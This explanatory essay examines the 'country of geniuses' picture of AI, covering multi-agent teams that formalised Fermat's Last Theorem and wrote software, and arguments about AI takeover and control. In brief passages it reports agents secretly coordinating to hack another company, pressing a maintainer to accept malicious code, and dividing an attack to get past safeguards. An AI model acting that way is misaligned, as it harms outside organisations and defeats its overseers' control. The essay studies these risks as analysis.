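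A population of copies also wouldn't stay the size of a country for long. If 50 million copies doubled every year, they would outnumber the world's people in a little over seven years. Some readers of Amodei's January essay therefore thought it odd to focus on the moment when AI is as large as a country. Others replied that if we can't handle 50 million copies, we won't get the chance to handle trillions.

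### Agents that work in teams

In 2026 large groups of AI copies began to finish difficult projects together. One project was to rewrite Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem so that a computer could check every step. Mathematicians had expected this to take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents finished it in 11 days in August, proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

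The first attempts failed. The agents made some progress but soon lost track of what the others had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab. Prove2Me keeps a shared tree of mathematical statements, linked by proofs, so that people and AI can work on different parts at the same time (DAPLab, 2026). The agents used it to choose their next task and find results that others had already proved.

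The agents also corrected one another. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. On the third day, an agent gave up its planned proof because another had found a mistake in it. On the fourth, an agent noticed that a step another agent had expected to take days depended on a theorem that was expected to take months. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the final theorem.

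The copies had the same abilities and the same goal, yet they needed something like an institution before they could cooperate. They started using it far faster than a human country could build a civil service, but people had designed it for them. Cooperation was also unusually easy because they all wanted to prove the same theorem and used Lean, a proof-checking language, to settle every dispute about whether a proof was correct. An army has no comparable way to check its plans when choosing between them.

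Mediasat reports that 1,000 agents running a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, later did the same job in 30 hours. If the first team had about 50 agents, the second was 20 times as large and finished about nine times as fast. The models differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of team size, but it suggests that extra copies can help a lot even if each one adds less.

The first run also gives a rough check on Amodei's figures for speed. The agents wrote about six billion tokens, the short chunks of text that language models produce. Fifty agents would each have written about 126 tokens a second, roughly 40 times as fast as a person talks. At Fable 5.2's public price, this output would cost about $240,000.

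Other teams have written software. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents used $20,000 of computing to write a 100,000-line program that translates code into instructions for a processor. More than 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents built a prototype operating system in eight days, starting from an empty folder. But Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that people often use a team where a single agent would do better, and that some spend months on elaborate setups they don't need.

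### Uneven skills, robots and break-ins

AI is less evenly capable than the phrase "country of geniuses" suggests. The researcher Ethan Mollick, whom Zvi quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning roughly that it is much better at some things than at others. For example, companies put special effort into coding, so a model's skill there may be a poor guide to how well it would run a ministry or negotiate a treaty. A country of copies would also share the same weak spots, so the copies could not make up for each other's weaknesses as human colleagues usually can.

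AI's lack of a body may matter less over time. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can control robots well enough to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap, including tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. The model also designed three working electronic devices, though Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* notes that Diode, a circuit board company, helped manufacture them. Amodei argues that AI may not need bodies to control events, because people already do a great deal for others they have never met. They do, but most expect a salary from an employer that a court can hold to its promises.

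AI agents have also broken into other organizations' computers during tests. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a group of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company. This is strong evidence that AI can reach places its developers didn't intend. But breaking into a network doesn't give the intruder control of territory. The intruder may steal data or shut down machines, while the owners still hold the building and can disconnect the power.

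Agents have also tried to influence people. In another case Anderson describes, Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing the person in charge of a public software project to accept malicious code. This is a small example of the persuasion route, far short of persuading a government to surrender.

### Would the copies be on the same side?

Fifty million people would have many different motives, so a government could expect some of them to be dangerous and most not to be. The outcome is much less predictable with 50 million copies of one AI model. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of being willing to join a violent takeover. About 500,000 people would then be willing, and the rest could try to stop them. If instead the AI model has a 1% chance of being willing and every copy shares its motives, there is a 99% chance that no copy is willing and a 1% chance that all 50 million are.

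Amodei rejects as too theoretical the argument that AI will inevitably seek power, and says models pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from. But he worries that some could become destructive for stranger reasons, such as imitating the rebellious machines in science fiction, taking a moral idea to an extreme, or concluding that they are playing a video game where the goal is to defeat everyone else. Models can also behave differently in different situations, so one that behaves well in tests may not do so later.

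That variation could also divide the copies, because some might refuse to join the others' plans. But the OpenAI agents that hacked another company cooperated in secret, which gives some support to Karnofsky's assumption that AI systems would work together.

Anderson concludes that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each one seems safe alone. For example, a hacking group got past safeguards by dividing an attack among several agents. A group could also be safe even if its individual agents are not, if some of them report what the others are doing. Copies might find it easier than people to fight for a common cause, because losing one copy does the others little harm and they have no families to consider. But one company may use a model to attack a network while another uses the same model to defend it. Whether the copies on each side help each other or do their jobs could matter more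 than how clever they are.

### Other ways to read the phrase

Amodei uses the country of geniuses mainly as a security warning. He thinks a competent official would probably call it "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century". The comparison makes sense as a reason to prepare, since a government has to plan for dangers that may never arrive. It is a weaker guide to what will probably happen, because AI systems would resemble a separate country only if they already had a common government and some independence from their owners.

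On the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Dwarkesh Patel predicts that automated companies will outcompete everyone else in the usual capitalist ways, without any single AI outthinking the world. He notes that developers train AI to be good at valuable tasks such as coding, which has little to do with gaining power. One reader replied that this shouldn't reassure anyone, because AI systems can communicate more easily with one another than with people, and groups of them could keep pulling further ahead.

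If Patel is right, the existing state might never face an attack. Its companies would replace their workers and managers with AI, or lose customers to companies that did. The government could still tax and regulate the winning companies, at least while it had enough money and independent advice. The country's people could lose much of their influence without any foreign country imposing terms on them.

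Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the world more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They argue that people have always gained power through technology, so we should compare AI with people who use AI, not with people working unaided. They expect the intelligence to be mostly a tool inside existing organizations, which in their view makes a country of geniuses the wrong picture.

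In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, a country of AI copies would have trouble winning by persuasion, however many copies it had. Their argument that adoption will be slow is stronger for the whole economy than for war. If one army reorganizes around AI quickly, it may not matter that most offices take another 20 years.

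Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks the way today's language models learn prevents models like them from becoming a country of geniuses in the full sense. Most of a model's knowledge is in its weights, which are numbers set during training. New ideas have to fit into its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Humanity started with no textbooks and built language, science and industry over thousands of years. Byrnes doubts that millions of language models sealed in a box for that long could do the same.

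One reply is that developers could train each new model on what millions of copies of the last one had learned. Byrnes expects this to preserve the copies' mistakes along with their discoveries, so later models would get worse. Mathematics largely avoids the problem because a computer can check each proof before a model trains on it. The agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem also kept thousands of new results in a shared library outside their weights, but they were following a proof that people had already found. In politics or war, it is much harder to tell which lessons are worth keeping.

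Byrnes expects someone to invent a kind of AI that learns more like people do. He fears that it would be ruthless, and reluctantly puts the chance of disaster at about 90%. He thinks "a nation of geniuses" is a poor description of current AI but a reasonable one of what may come next.

### A state with AI

The most practical objection to the thought experiment is that AI won't all belong to one side. Several American companies have very capable models, and Chinese companies are only months behind. If a country of geniuses appeared in one company's data center, it would soon face similar countries in other companies' data centers. Each would also depend on a government with police, soldiers and power stations.

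A state that uses AI therefore looks more likely to win than AI alone. Suppose success depends on the harmonic mean of ability and physical resources, as in the earlier model of research. AI alone, with an ability of 100 and resources of 1, scores about 2. A state whose AI is half as able but which has ten times the resources scores about 17. The result depends on the numbers chosen, but whenever both ability and resources are essential, a side with plenty of one and almost none of the other does badly. Amodei seems to accept this in the June essay, where the geniuses work for an existing nation.

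Karnofsky argues that having many owners who keep one another in check wouldn't help if AI systems everywhere had different goals from people and were willing to work together. It wouldn't matter who owned them, because the contest would be between all the AI and all the people. But this cooperation is an assumption. The incidents Anderson describes are limited evidence for it, because in each case the agents ran on models from a single developer. They don't show that models from different developers, such as Claude and a Chinese model, would side with each other against their owners.

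Ownership may also be less evenly spread than one would expect from the number of companies. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to everyone, but only organizations it has vetted can use Mythos 5.2, which runs on the same model without the restrictions on high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology. A developer that kept its best model to itself could gain a lead over most governments. Amodei worries about this and says neither companies nor governments can safely have complete control of AI. He cites the East India Company as a business that took on some of the powers of a state.

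That company had about 200,000 soldiers by the early 1800s, most of them Indian, and ruled much of India. But it relied on a charter from the British Parliament, and after a large rebellion in 1857 the British government took over its territory and army. An AI company would be in a weaker position at first, because it has no army and its data centers are inside a country that has one.

A government could still lose control after taking charge of the AI. A government that used AI to plan its wars, fly its drones and guard its networks would have the land and factories that AI alone lacks, but it would depend on AI copies whose motives it couldn't fully check. Amodei suggests training autonomous weapons to respond to legitimate oversight, or giving a court or legal panel an off switch. Either safeguard would have to work even against the wishes of the AI or the leader giving it orders.
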